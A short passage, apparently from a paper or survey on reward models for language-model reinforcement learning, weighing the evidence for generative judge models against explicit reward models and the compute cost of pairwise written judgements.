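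These results come from fixed pairs of answers, so they are weaker evidence than GRAM's PPO runs. *R-Align* found that correct verdicts are a poor guide to the quality of the trained policy. Written judgements also take a lot of compute during reinforcement learning. Comparing every pair in a group of eight answers takes 28 judgements, so at 1,000 tokens each the reward model writes 28,000 tokens for a single prompt. An explicit reward model only needs to read each of the eight answers once.
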